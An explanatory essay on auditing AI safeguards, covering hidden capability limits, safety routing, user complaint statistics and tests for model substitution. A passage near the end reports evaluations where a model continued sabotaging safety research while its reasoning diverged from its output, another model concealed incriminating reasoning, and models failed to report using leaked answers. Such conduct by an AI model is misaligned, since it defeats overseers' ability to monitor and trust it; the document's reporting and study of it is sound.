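Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed on 29 September, each company also promises to have an outside auditor assess whether its controls work and to send the results to an independent committee of its board. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary. It does not establish a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two companies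 could both keep their promise with audits of very different quality.

State law could add a duty to be audited. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028, and California legislators have considered a registry of AI auditors. A registry could help the public identify auditors, but it would not by itself require any company to hire one.

### Dependence, timing and trust

The usual objection is that auditors need the goodwill of the companies they examine. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol opens by noting that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of the new assessors' teams and choose which staff they meet.

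Employees may also hesitate to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said publicly that they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

Evaluators' financial ties to AI companies are a further problem. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody who has other significant business with an AI company should serve as its embedded evaluator.

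Supporters can reply that evaluators have published unwelcome findings anyway. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) states that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company had relied on a weak survey of its staff. This shows that an evaluator can criticise a company that gives it access, but it doesn't show how often evaluators hold back. The rules on payment and contracts that Brundage and colleagues propose would address the risk of their holding back more directly.

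Auditors also work more slowly than the companies. METR published its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November, while a company can change a filter in a day. Brundage and colleagues accept that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding to lapse when those conditions change. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters such as management once or twice a year, review new releases and serious incidents as they happen, and use software to monitor the rest continuously. This would require a permanent arrangement, but Apollo's team will be at OpenAI for only four months.

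Small teams can read only a fraction of the material. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and left much of the analysis to AI agents that they considered much less reliable than people. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that Anthropic's comparison with bank supervision works against it, because large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure, while Anthropic has six people from METR.

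Finally, users who can't check the company can't check the auditor's evidence either. Auditors can limit this problem by saying which conclusions depend on confidential information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that it notes every case where the companies removed something important to its conclusions. Readers still have to trust that statement, but METR would risk its reputation if it were false.

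Brundage and colleagues also warn that people may read too much into an audit, as they do in accountancy, where the public often believes that an audit guarantees there was no fraud. The four levels are meant to prevent this, but most users who saw "independently audited" on a chatbot's home page probably couldn't tell whether it meant level 1 or level 3.

### User reports as leads for auditors

Expert auditing can include users. Konrad and colleagues count input from affected people among their four kinds of evidence, because these people notice harms that evaluators miss. They want this input documented and assessed against set criteria so that it doesn't become a popularity vote. Auditors could use it in Brundage and colleagues' reviews after serious incidents.

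Suppose 300 people report that a chatbot refused questions about medicines and breastfeeding. An auditor could notice the common topic and write several hundred similar questions, along with some dangerous ones. Running them with the classifier on and off would show whether the classifier or the model's training caused the refusals. The auditor could then measure how many dangerous requests a looser classifier would let through, and repeat the test after the company changed the classifier.

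In this design, users report where the product fails them, and the auditor makes the comparison they cannot. This design would work less well for harm that the safeguards miss, which users rarely notice or report. If auditors investigated only complaints, they would spend most of their time on over-blocking, so they would also need to run tests that no complaint had prompted.

Auditors would also have to receive users' reports directly or see all of the company's complaint records, since a company that chose which ones to pass on could steer the audit. Anthropic's ban on access to customer data may prevent METR from reading the conversations behind a complaint unless users send them in. None of the tasks OpenAI announced in November for its four assessors involves users' complaints.

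## Can users see when a safeguard acts?

User reports can help an auditor find a faulty filter only if users notice that something happened. In September 2025, ChatGPT users discovered that the service was quietly sending some of their messages to a different model. In June 2026, Anthropic released a model that gave some users weakened answers without notice.

### ChatGPT's unannounced switches

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT began using a router, a program that picks one of several versions of the model for each request. Fortune (2025) reported that many users had assumed GPT-5 was a single model and resented their lack of control. Some suspected OpenAI of deliberately misleading them.

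On 2 September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. It would do this, for example, when a conversation showed signs of "acute distress", whichever model the user had chosen. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI will add new safety features to ChatGPT after criticism*, OpenAI considered these models more consistent and harder to manipulate. The blogger Reece (2025), who quoted the announcement, welcomed the change and regretted only that it had not come earlier.

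On 27 September, users reported that ChatGPT was already switching models. The next day, a user called lex-au (2025) published *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, which used conversation data to show that prompts meant for the standard GPT-5 setting had gone to gpt-5-chat-safety, a model OpenAI had not documented. The Decoder reports that emotional or personal messages often triggered the switch even when they were harmless, as did questions about the chatbot's persona or awareness. A second model seemed to handle requests that might involve something illegal. ChatGPT did not notify users of the switches.

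Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded on 28 September that OpenAI had started testing a safety router for "sensitive and emotional topics". Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, reproduced the statement. Turley said that the router worked one message at a time and switched models temporarily, and that ChatGPT would say which model was active if the user asked. His statement confirmed the users' main finding, although he did not name gpt-5-chat-safety or explain what counted as sensitive.

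Many of the people who complained were paying subscribers. Nield reports in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that they couldn't turn the routing off, and quotes one who objected to "secret safety routers". Calling the routers secret was only partly fair, because OpenAI had announced the plan 25 days before users reported the switches. But anyone who had read the announcement would have expected a switch during a crisis, not after a question about the chatbot's awareness. Users also couldn't tell from the announcement which of their own replies had come from the other model.

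The users' proof depended on data that identified the model; without it, their only evidence would have been a change in tone. A month later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) announced that the company had trained ChatGPT's default model to recognise distress better, which by OpenAI's own count cut unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80%. That may well be better for people in distress, but when a safeguard is trained into the default model, users have no second model's name to find.

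### The hidden limit in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a 319-page system card, a document that describes a model's safeguards and the developer's tests. When Fable 5's classifiers detected risky requests about cybersecurity or biology, users saw that an older model had taken over. However, Fable 5 would itself answer, less effectively, requests about frontier AI development, such as help with designing AI chips or building the systems used to train large models. The original card stated that "these safeguards will not be visible to the user" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

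The card listed three methods as examples. Prompt modification changes the text the model receives. Steering vectors are numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning retrains a small set of values instead of the whole model. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi quotes a further assurance that Claude would "still respond helpfully to user requests" and that the methods would have little effect on anything except frontier AI development.

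Anthropic estimated in the original card that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), as revised on 11 June, omits both figures from its description of the safeguard.

Researchers began to object within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopolies. Other critics objected to the limit itself. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI said that Anthropic was using its top model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. He said this would concentrate power, a concern that notifying users would not address.

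The day after the release, Anthropic agreed to make the safeguard visible to users. Willison (2026) reproduces its announcement that flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8, the older model already used for cybersecurity and biology, and that users would "see this every time it happens". Software using the model would receive a reason for the refusal. The company apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" but kept the restriction. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports that Anthropic also defended the restriction as a national security measure to stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their chips.

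The original card disclosed the limit and said that Fable 5 would not fall back to another model. Some coverage nevertheless credits users with detecting the limit. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* says researchers found that Fable 5 was quietly sending requests to a lesser model, and that the documentation did not disclose this. Quiroz-Gutierrez also describes the original limit as a switch to a weaker model, but correctly says that the information came from the card. Goldman traces the protests to the card's disclosure. None of these reports describes a test that revealed the weakened answers.

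Users therefore learned about the limit from Anthropic's disclosure. Otherwise they might not have found out for a long time, because most would never have received an affected answer, and a mediocre answer about training software would not have looked suspicious when models already give mediocre answers without the limit.

### The trade-off between notices and false positives

Willison reproduces Anthropic's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. The company said it could aim an invisible safeguard more narrowly, which let it release the model quickly with very few false positives.

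If a rival company asks Fable 5 to help build a training system and gets a notice, it can reword the request until the notice stops appearing, learning more about what the classifier catches with each attempt. Anthropic can make this harder by having the classifier also flag harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones. If the answers get worse without a notice, the rival can't easily tell whether a new wording has worked, so Anthropic can keep the classifier narrow.

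Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company deliberately made its cybersecurity classifiers broad enough to block some requests that were probably harmless. It made this "safety margin" larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. After researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards, Anthropic trained another classifier that blocked their technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

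According to the system card, 20.9% of Fable 5's trials on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of practical programming tasks, hit a safety refusal and finished on Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88% for Mythos 5, the same underlying model without those safeguards. The 20.9% can't be compared directly with the 0.03% for the hidden limit, because each trial involved many steps and the refusals could come from other classifiers. The safeguards' margin also exists to catch more harmful requests and make jailbreaks harder, so Anthropic might want much of it even if users never saw a notice.

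Hiding the limit would not have stopped a determined rival either. Rivals already knew from the card that the limit existed, and they could have tested for it by giving the same task to Fable 5 and another strong model and comparing the answers. That takes longer than reading a notice, so secrecy would have slowed their probing.

Critics reply that secretly weakening a model's answers can spoil honest work. Willison objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies". Suppose a university team asks Fable 5 to write code for two ways of training a model, and the safeguard weakens only the second program. The team may publish the false finding that the second method is worse. If the team were notified, it would know to discard the result or use another model.

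A hidden limit also gives users reason to doubt answers it did not affect. A weak answer picked at random from all traffic is almost certainly an ordinary mistake. But researchers who don't know exactly what the classifier catches can't rule out interference in their own work, and some of them face a risk well above average. If the affected organisations sent 1% of all traffic and received all the weakened answers, about 3% of their requests would be affected, a hundred times the overall rate.

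The choice between the two designs therefore depends on how much harm each false positive does, as well as how many there are. A visible false positive is annoying, but the user can reword the request or go elsewhere. Users have no reason to do either when the false positive is hidden, because the worse answer looks normal and they rely on it. Anthropic has explained why hiding the limit let it release Fable 5 sooner, but it has not shown that the hidden version would have harmed honest users less.

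### What companies tell users now

Anthropic now notifies users whenever its apps switch models. This includes when Opus 5.5 flags a request about frontier AI development and the request goes to Opus 5. According to Anthropic, the conversation then stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. Users can also turn off automatic switching. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and they can edit the request or choose another model.

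Anthropic says it is improving its classifiers partly by using "account trust signals", but it doesn't explain what they are. Two people could therefore send the same message and only one of them get a notice, and neither could tell why.

In early 2026, OpenAI introduced a similar system for its coding agent, Codex, with the model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that automated monitors send suspicious cybersecurity requests to the less capable GPT-5.2. A notice appeared first in the command-line version, and OpenAI promised to add it to the other versions. Programmers could also see in their request logs which model had responded.

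Other OpenAI safeguards are harder to see. In a safety overview, OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra's stricter refusals for high-risk users but does not mention telling those users about them. OpenAI also describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier conversations that ChatGPT can use in rare, high-risk situations. According to OpenAI, these notes help ChatGPT recognise warning signs in a later conversation that looks harmless on its own. A reply can therefore be more cautious because of something the user wrote in a different chat.

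| Safeguard | What the user sees in the app | What a program receives |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's fallback on Opus 5.5 | A notice and the name of the model that answered | A refusal reason, or another model's answer if the deployer has set that up |
| Anthropic's block on extracting the model's reasoning | A blocked request | A refusal reason |
| A refusal by an Anthropic model itself | Ordinary text | Ordinary text |
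| OpenAI's rerouting in Codex, as introduced in 2026 | A notice, at first only in the command-line version | The responding model's name in the request log |
| OpenAI's routing of sensitive ChatGPT messages, as described in September 2025 | No notice, but the model's name if the user asks | Does not apply |

The notices mostly cover cases where a separate system blocks a request or changes the model. When training or a system prompt makes the model itself more cautious, users usually have to infer it from the reply.

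### Published rules and system prompts

Users can read published rules to learn how a model is supposed to behave. When Anthropic published Claude's constitution, it promised to be open about where Claude's behaviour differs from the document. For Mythos 5, the company picked 40 areas where the constitution gives specific guidance and scored the model on 15 dimensions, including honesty and avoiding harm. Mythos 5 matched or beat every other Claude model in the comparison on all 15.

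Users can learn little about any single answer from these scores, because they compare models with one another and are based on artificial conversations. A user who had read in the constitution that Claude should be honest and helpful might also not have suspected that Anthropic would weaken some of its answers. Anthropic did disclose this in the system card, but the card is 319 pages long and few ordinary users will read it.

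System prompts are more specific because they contain instructions the model receives. Anthropic's tests found that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 responded worse than earlier models in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. The company says it largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt on claude.ai. Part of the protection for very vulnerable users was therefore text that the company can rewrite at any time. If it publishes each version with a date, users can see what changed and compare the model's answers before and after.

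Products that other companies build on the same model would not automatically get this protection. A published prompt also leaves out classifiers and changes to the model's internal calculations. Showing that the service used that prompt in a particular conversation would require something like the signed records described earlier.

### Asking the model about itself

Asking ChatGPT which model is active, as Turley advised, may not reveal which model wrote the previous reply, because the router handles each message separately. For example, the safety model may reply to a message about a bereavement, and the default model may then answer the user's question by correctly naming itself. The question could also cause a switch, since users found that questions about the chatbot's persona or awareness did so.

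A model can report only what it has information about. It can repeat its name or a safety rule if either is in its system prompt. Steering vectors and fine-tuning add no text to the conversation, so the model has nothing to quote if someone asks whether they affected its answer.

Anthropic has tested how truthful its models are about themselves when their instructions encourage them to lie. In one test, the system prompt told the model to play a human professional, such as a fertility counsellor, and users asked, usually directly, whether they were talking to a person. Fable 5 admitted to being an AI 99% of the time. In a harder version, the prompt pressed the model to stay in character and users asked indirectly, for example by requesting a phone call. Fable 5's rate fell to 59%, and the other models in the test ranged from 48% to 71%. Asking plainly is therefore the better approach for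 a user who suspects hidden instructions, although it is simpler for a model to admit to being an AI than to admit to having a confidential safety rule.

Models also sometimes make up an answer when a question contains a false assumption. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on 500 prompts that asked it to use a tool it did not have, such as one for running code. It avoided inventing a result 87% of the time, compared with 95% for Opus 4.8. On another 500 prompts that referred to something missing, such as an attachment or an earlier conversation, Mythos 5 avoided making up the content 82% of the time. Anthropic chose the tool prompts to be difficult, so the error rate in ordinary use is probably lower. But if a user asks "Which filter changed my message?" when no filter ran, the model may still confidently describe one.

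Another test let Claude models see leaked answers to the problems they were solving. Nearly all of them admitted it when asked afterwards. But Mythos 5 failed to report leaks about a quarter of the time, even when explicitly instructed to. All the Claude models tested were less likely to mention using a leak if the instructions called this "cheating".

A reasoning model's written reasoning is imperfect evidence because it doesn't always match what the model does. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Claude models records in which an AI had already begun to sabotage safety research. Mythos 5 continued the sabotage 14% of the time. Where it did so and the record included reasoning, its reasoning and output disagreed in 69% of cases, compared with none for Opus 4.8. The scenario was artificial, and the institute warns that the models could recognise its tests when asked. OpenAI reports a similar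 problem with Astra, which can control its written reasoning better than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

Users often can't read this reasoning in full. Anthropic blocks requests for a word-for-word copy because rivals could use one to train their own models. Users can ask Claude why it did something, but they have nothing to compare its explanation against. When Anthropic interviewed Mythos 5, the model repeatedly asked the company to check what it said about itself against evidence from its internal workings. None of these tests measured whether a model can tell a user that a safeguard has changed its answer.

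### Measuring the cost of a notice

A developer could run an experiment to measure how much notices weaken a safeguard. Two groups of testers would try to get forbidden help from the same model with the same classifier. One group would see a notice each time the classifier acted, while the other would get weakened answers without a notice. If the first group succeeded more often or in fewer attempts, the difference would show how much the notices had helped.

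The developer could then broaden the classifier for the first group until both groups succeeded equally often, and run both versions on the same large sample of harmless requests. If the hidden version wrongly flagged 3 requests in 10,000 and the visible version flagged 6, most researchers would probably accept the 3 extra false positives in exchange for a notice. If the visible version flagged 300, Anthropic's original choice would be easier to defend.

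A third group could get the notice a day late. Attackers would lose the quick feedback that helps them reword requests, while a research team could still throw out affected results before publishing.

Anthropic's own data can't replace this experiment. The company announced the change one day after the release, and on 12 June it suspended Fable 5 for everyone because of US export controls. Users regained access on 1 July, and by then the company had also changed its cybersecurity classifiers. But if Anthropic published the share of requests that the visible safeguard now flags, outsiders could at least compare it with the original estimate of 0.03%.

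The experiment would not show how ChatGPT should handle emotional messages, because a person in distress is usually not trying to get around a filter. For those messages, OpenAI would need to measure whether a notice makes people less willing to keep talking or seek help, and how many of the messages it reroutes come from people who are not in distress.

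## Can users tell a real fault from chance?

A user who sees a notice learns that a safeguard acted once, but not whether it works properly, because every filter makes some mistakes and a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. Users need many attempts to distinguish a fault from this ordinary variation, and rarer faults take more attempts.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

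Suppose a filter lets through 1 in every 1,000 of the requests it should block. If *p* is the failure rate and *n* is the number of relevant requests, the chance of seeing no failure is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.001 and *n* = 100, this comes to 0.90, so someone who tries 100 times will see a perfect record about nine times out of ten. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, they need

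*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p*

or about 3,000 requests. The shortcut also works in reverse. A user who has made 100 relevant requests without a failure can be 95% confident only that the filter fails less than about 3% of the time. Requests for recipes don't count towards the 100, because the filter has nothing to catch in them.

It takes more data to notice that a filter has got worse. When failures rise from *p*₁ to *p*₂, the number of requests needed in each period is roughly

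*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the change. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% therefore takes about 2,300 requests before the change and 2,300 after it. A user who made ten relevant requests a day would need more than seven months of records from each period.

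Large faults are much easier to detect. If a filter that used to block 95% of a set of test requests now blocks only 50%, the formula gives about 12 requests per period as the number needed to detect the change. The formula is unreliable for such small numbers, but 20 or 30 requests would usually be enough.

### What pooling adds and biased reporting takes away

Thirty users with 100 relevant requests each have 3,000 between them, so together they can find a fault that each of them would probably miss. But they have to record the requests that went normally as well as the failures, because no one can work out a failure rate from forty complaints on a forum without knowing how many requests people made.

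Pooling also adds less when one user's results tend to resemble each other, for example because the company treats some accounts more strictly. If each user makes *m* requests, and *ρ* measures that resemblance on a scale from 0 to 1, then *N* requests are worth only

*N* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

independent ones. With *ρ* = 0.05, 3,000 requests from 30 users are worth about 500, while 3,000 from 300 users are worth about 2,100. It therefore helps more to recruit new people than to ask the same people to do more.

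Biased reporting is harder to correct. A product might handle a million requests a week and fail on 0.1% of them. If users report 5% of the failures and complain about 0.1% of the good answers, the company receives about 50 complaints about real failures and 1,000 about good answers. If the failure rate doubles, the total rises from about 1,050 to 1,100. Chance alone would typically move the total by about 30, so the rise would be easy to overlook.

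Now suppose the product stays the same, but a popular post makes people complain 50% more often. The total rises to more than 1,500. Someone who saw only the totals would suspect a fault in the wrong week, and collecting more complaints wouldn't fix this. The problem is worse for missed harm, because users report so little of it that even a large increase in harm might hardly affect the total.

### Two waves of complaints about Claude

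Anthropic has twice published a detailed account of a period when users complained, its own tests did not show the problem at first, and engineers later found real causes. These faults made Claude's answers worse and were not safeguard failures, but they are still natural experiments on whether users can detect an unannounced fault.

The first account, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), covers August and September 2025. Users began to report worse answers in early August, but Anthropic found the reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. It began investigating in late August, when complaints had become more frequent and persistent, and found three overlapping bugs.

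The oldest bug, which dated from 5 August, at first sent about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer conversations. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the error far more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

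If the 0.8% of requests originally misrouted had been spread evenly among users, a user who sent 100 requests would have had about a 55% chance of at least one being misrouted. But the routing was "sticky", so a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have the next one sent there too. Some users got a run of bad answers while others saw nothing wrong, so their reports contradicted each other.

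The second bug began on 25 August and made some models occasionally insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. A single such answer was good evidence of a fault. The third bug began at about the same time and sometimes made the software discard the most likely next word. It depended on unrelated conditions, such as which operations had run before, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed this bug on Haiku 3.5 and removed it from Opus 3 after noticing matching user reports. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution.

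Anthropic's tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, especially if users had not submitted them as feedback. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the company didn't immediately connect them to that day's traffic change. It later said users' examples and descriptions had helped it isolate the causes.

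The second wave came in March and April 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces it to three changes in Claude Code and two related products:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make Claude Code faster. It explained the change in the product, but users said the tool seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed it on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it tried to save users money by clearing old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software cleared it again at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
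- On 16 April, it added a system prompt instruction that limited Claude to 25 words between uses of its tools and usually 100 words in a final answer. This reduced the quality of its code, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

Neither Anthropic's tests nor its employees' use of the product reproduced the problems at first. Two unrelated internal changes made the memory bug hard to reproduce, and finding and confirming its cause took more than a week. The word limits had passed several weeks of testing, and one test showed a 3% drop only when engineers removed instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. Anthropic says it was ultimately able to find and fix the faults because people sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples.

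In both waves of complaints, users were right that something had changed before the company could show it. They were much less able to identify the cause, since several faults were affecting different groups at different times. Neither account includes the number of similar waves that had no cause, so two cases aren't enough to estimate how often users are right.

The result applies best to over-blocking. A teacher who asks similar biology questions every week could notice a new pattern of refusals, much as programmers noticed worse code, and would have a reason to complain. The result applies poorly to missed harm, because most users would have nothing to complain about.

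The cases also show that a developer's tests can miss the effect of a short edit to a system prompt. Part of Claude's protection for people who mention suicide is in a system prompt, so a badly tested edit could weaken that protection. The people affected might be less willing than programmers to share their conversations with an engineer.

### Testing which model is answering

Some researchers use statistics instead of users' impressions to check whether a service is providing the model it advertises. They mostly study endpoints, the addresses that other people's software uses to reach a company's models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) checked 24 endpoints run by unofficial resellers and found that 11 failed a test of the model's identity. Some endpoints advertised as GPT-5 gave answers more like those of GLM-4 or DeepSeek-V3.

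One answer rarely proves a substitution, because a model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random. The tests therefore compare two distributions, meaning the range of answers each source gives and how often it gives them. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect answers to the same prompts from a trusted copy and from the service. They count how many positions in each pair of answers contain the same token, then calculate

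difference = agreement within the trusted answers + agreement within the service's answers − 2 × agreement between the two sets

The result should be close to zero if both sets come from the same model. A tester can see how large a difference chance can produce by shuffling the answers between the two sets many times and recalculating the result after each shuffle.

Gao and colleagues used a test to detect hidden watermarks and quantisation, which saves money by storing a model's numbers less precisely. With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4%. They then tested 31 endpoints for Meta's Llama models, for less than $1 per audit, and flagged 11. Some differed from Meta's version as much as a completely different model would.

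*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) later found the method less dependable. The detection rate for quantised versions of smaller models was usually close to 5%, about what false alarms alone would produce. A company can also recognise unusual test prompts and send only those to the genuine model.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses ordinary questions to make this harder. The researchers send each of 100 prompts to the service once and to their own copy of the model 100 times. They score each answer by how far down the model's list of likely tokens its tokens fall, then rank the service's answer against the 100 from their copy. If the models match, the service's ranks across all the prompts should spread evenly from top to bottom. Too many ranks near one end suggest a different model.

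Zhu and colleagues varied the share of answers that came from an altered model between 0 and 100% and averaged the detection rate over that range. The average was 39 to 64% for models with 4-bit precision, but close to zero for two of the three models with 8-bit precision, which differ less from the original. In the test closest to detecting a weakened safeguard, the altered model had a hidden system prompt designed to defeat its safety training, and the average was 86 to 90%.

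IRIS, a test from July 2026, relies on the fact that language models are bad at being random. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, ask a service for random digits or strings and look for each model's characteristic biases. They need sample answers from a trusted service, but not the model itself. If a fraction *ε* of answers comes from a substitute, and a fraction *q* of the substitute's answers give it away, the number of requests needed is

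*m* = ln(1/*δ*) / (*εq*)

where *δ* is the acceptable chance of missing the substitution. For *δ* = 5%, this is the earlier rule of three divided by the failure rate. If 5% of answers come from a substitute and half of those give it away, the test needs about 120 requests. The formula assumes that the genuine model almost never produces the same telltale answers. When two models are harder to tell apart, the number grows with the square of the rarity, so a substitution one-tenth as common can take 100 times as many requests.

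In a simulation with 17 commercial and open models, a test using 80 requests detected a 30% substitution 85% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 1.7%. That detection rate covers 218 of the 272 possible pairs of models. The other 54 pairs were too hard to tell apart, often because the two models were closely related.

### When honest services look dishonest

A company can serve the model it advertises and still return unusual answers. It may raise the temperature, which makes the wording more random, or penalise repeated words. It may also add a system prompt or use different hardware. Zhu and colleagues found that one service always dropped the space at the start of an answer, which made Gao and colleagues' test raise an alarm every time. With the space restored, the alarm rate fell to 21%.

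Zhang and colleagues saw a similar problem when they compared companies offering the same open model. IRIS could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs, which the researchers attribute to differences in precision and computing software. A customer might care about such differences, but they don't show that anyone swapped the model.

In *API-TAIL*, published in October 2026, Mei, Tian and colleagues at the company TokenRhythm Technologies describe a test that tries to allow for honest variation. They run their own copy of the model and measure how surprising each of the service's answers is according to that copy. A higher temperature makes the whole batch more surprising, whereas occasionally substituting another model produces a few answers that stand out. The test first adjusts for the temperature that best fits the batch, then counts the answers whose surprise is more than three standard deviations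 above the value expected under the model.

The researchers used 16 to 19 honest configurations to set the number of outliers that triggers an alarm. For short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, for example, the test raises an alarm only if it finds more than 7 outliers in 200 answers. Across 26 ordinary endpoints that the researchers treated as honest, the highest false alarm rate was 6.9%. When they left repetition penalties and similar settings out of the honest configurations, the test wrongly flagged the model developer's own endpoint 27% of the time.

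With 200 requests, the test detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In one of the other three, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, and the test never detected it. Mei and colleagues also gave adapted versions of the two older tests the same allowance for honest variation, and in their main comparison neither detected any 10% substitutions. They were comparing their own method with rivals, so an independent repeat would be useful.

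| Test | What the tester needs | Requests to the service | Detection rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Answers from a trusted copy or an earlier date | About 250 | Median of 77% for quantised or watermarked models | Set at 5% |
| Zhu and colleagues | The model itself | 100 | Average of 86 to 90% for a hidden prompt that defeats safety training | Set at 5%; 6 to 9% on honest copies |
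| Zhang and colleagues | Answers from a trusted service | 80 | 85% for a 30% substitution, if the models are separable | 1.7% |
| Mei and colleagues | The model itself | 200 | At least 69% for a 10% substitution in 13 of 16 settings | At most 6.9% on ordinary endpoints |

The detection rates in the table don't rank the tests, because each team looked for different changes.

### What these tests could show about a safety filter

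A separate filter that blocks only dangerous requests leaves ordinary answers unchanged. If a company switched off its weapons filter, users who tested the model by requesting random digits or the next sentence of a Wikipedia article would get the same results as before.

The tests are better suited to detecting changes in the model or its instructions. Besides testing hidden prompts, Zhu and colleagues trained two models on 500 examples of harmful questions and answers. Their test detected the change after one pass through the data, but it would also detect harmless training. One endpoint in Mei and colleagues' study openly added its own system prompt, and their test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with longer ones. A test might therefore give the same result whether a help desk added a sensible safety instruction or removed one.

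To test a filter, users would have to send requests that it acts on, but these could be harmless. Suppose a group of biology teachers collects 200 harmless questions about toxins and infections, and a chatbot's filter currently flags 60% of them. If the teachers sent the same questions every month, they would have a good chance of detecting a fall in that share to about 46%. They would need notices or refusal codes to distinguish the filter's flags from the model's own refusals.

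This would show that the filter had changed, but not whether it had become worse. The company may have reduced false positives while still blocking every dangerous request. To find out, the teachers would need dangerous test requests and permission to send them. They also couldn't show that the filter ran on a particular stranger's conversation, which would take something like attestation.

Tests that require a copy of the model are also useless for ChatGPT and Claude, because their developers don't release the models. Outsiders can still compare a service's answers over time or with those of another service they trust.

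### Who could test for everyone else

Few people would send hundreds of prompts to check a chatbot, but one group could do it and publish the results. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities the models gave to possible next tokens. Changes in those probabilities can reveal a very small modification to a model. The researchers estimate that this method costs 14 cents a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test.

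The researchers found 37 suspected changes at seven companies, 34 of them affecting open models. When they asked some companies about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details. No company confirmed a change, so the researchers could not check those earlier detections against company records or learn the causes.

Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter supply these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a test that needs only the output text. The test searches for prompts where the model is almost equally likely to pick either of two next tokens, because even a small change to the model can alter how often it picks each one. It costs about one-thirtieth as much as the next cheapest text-only test.

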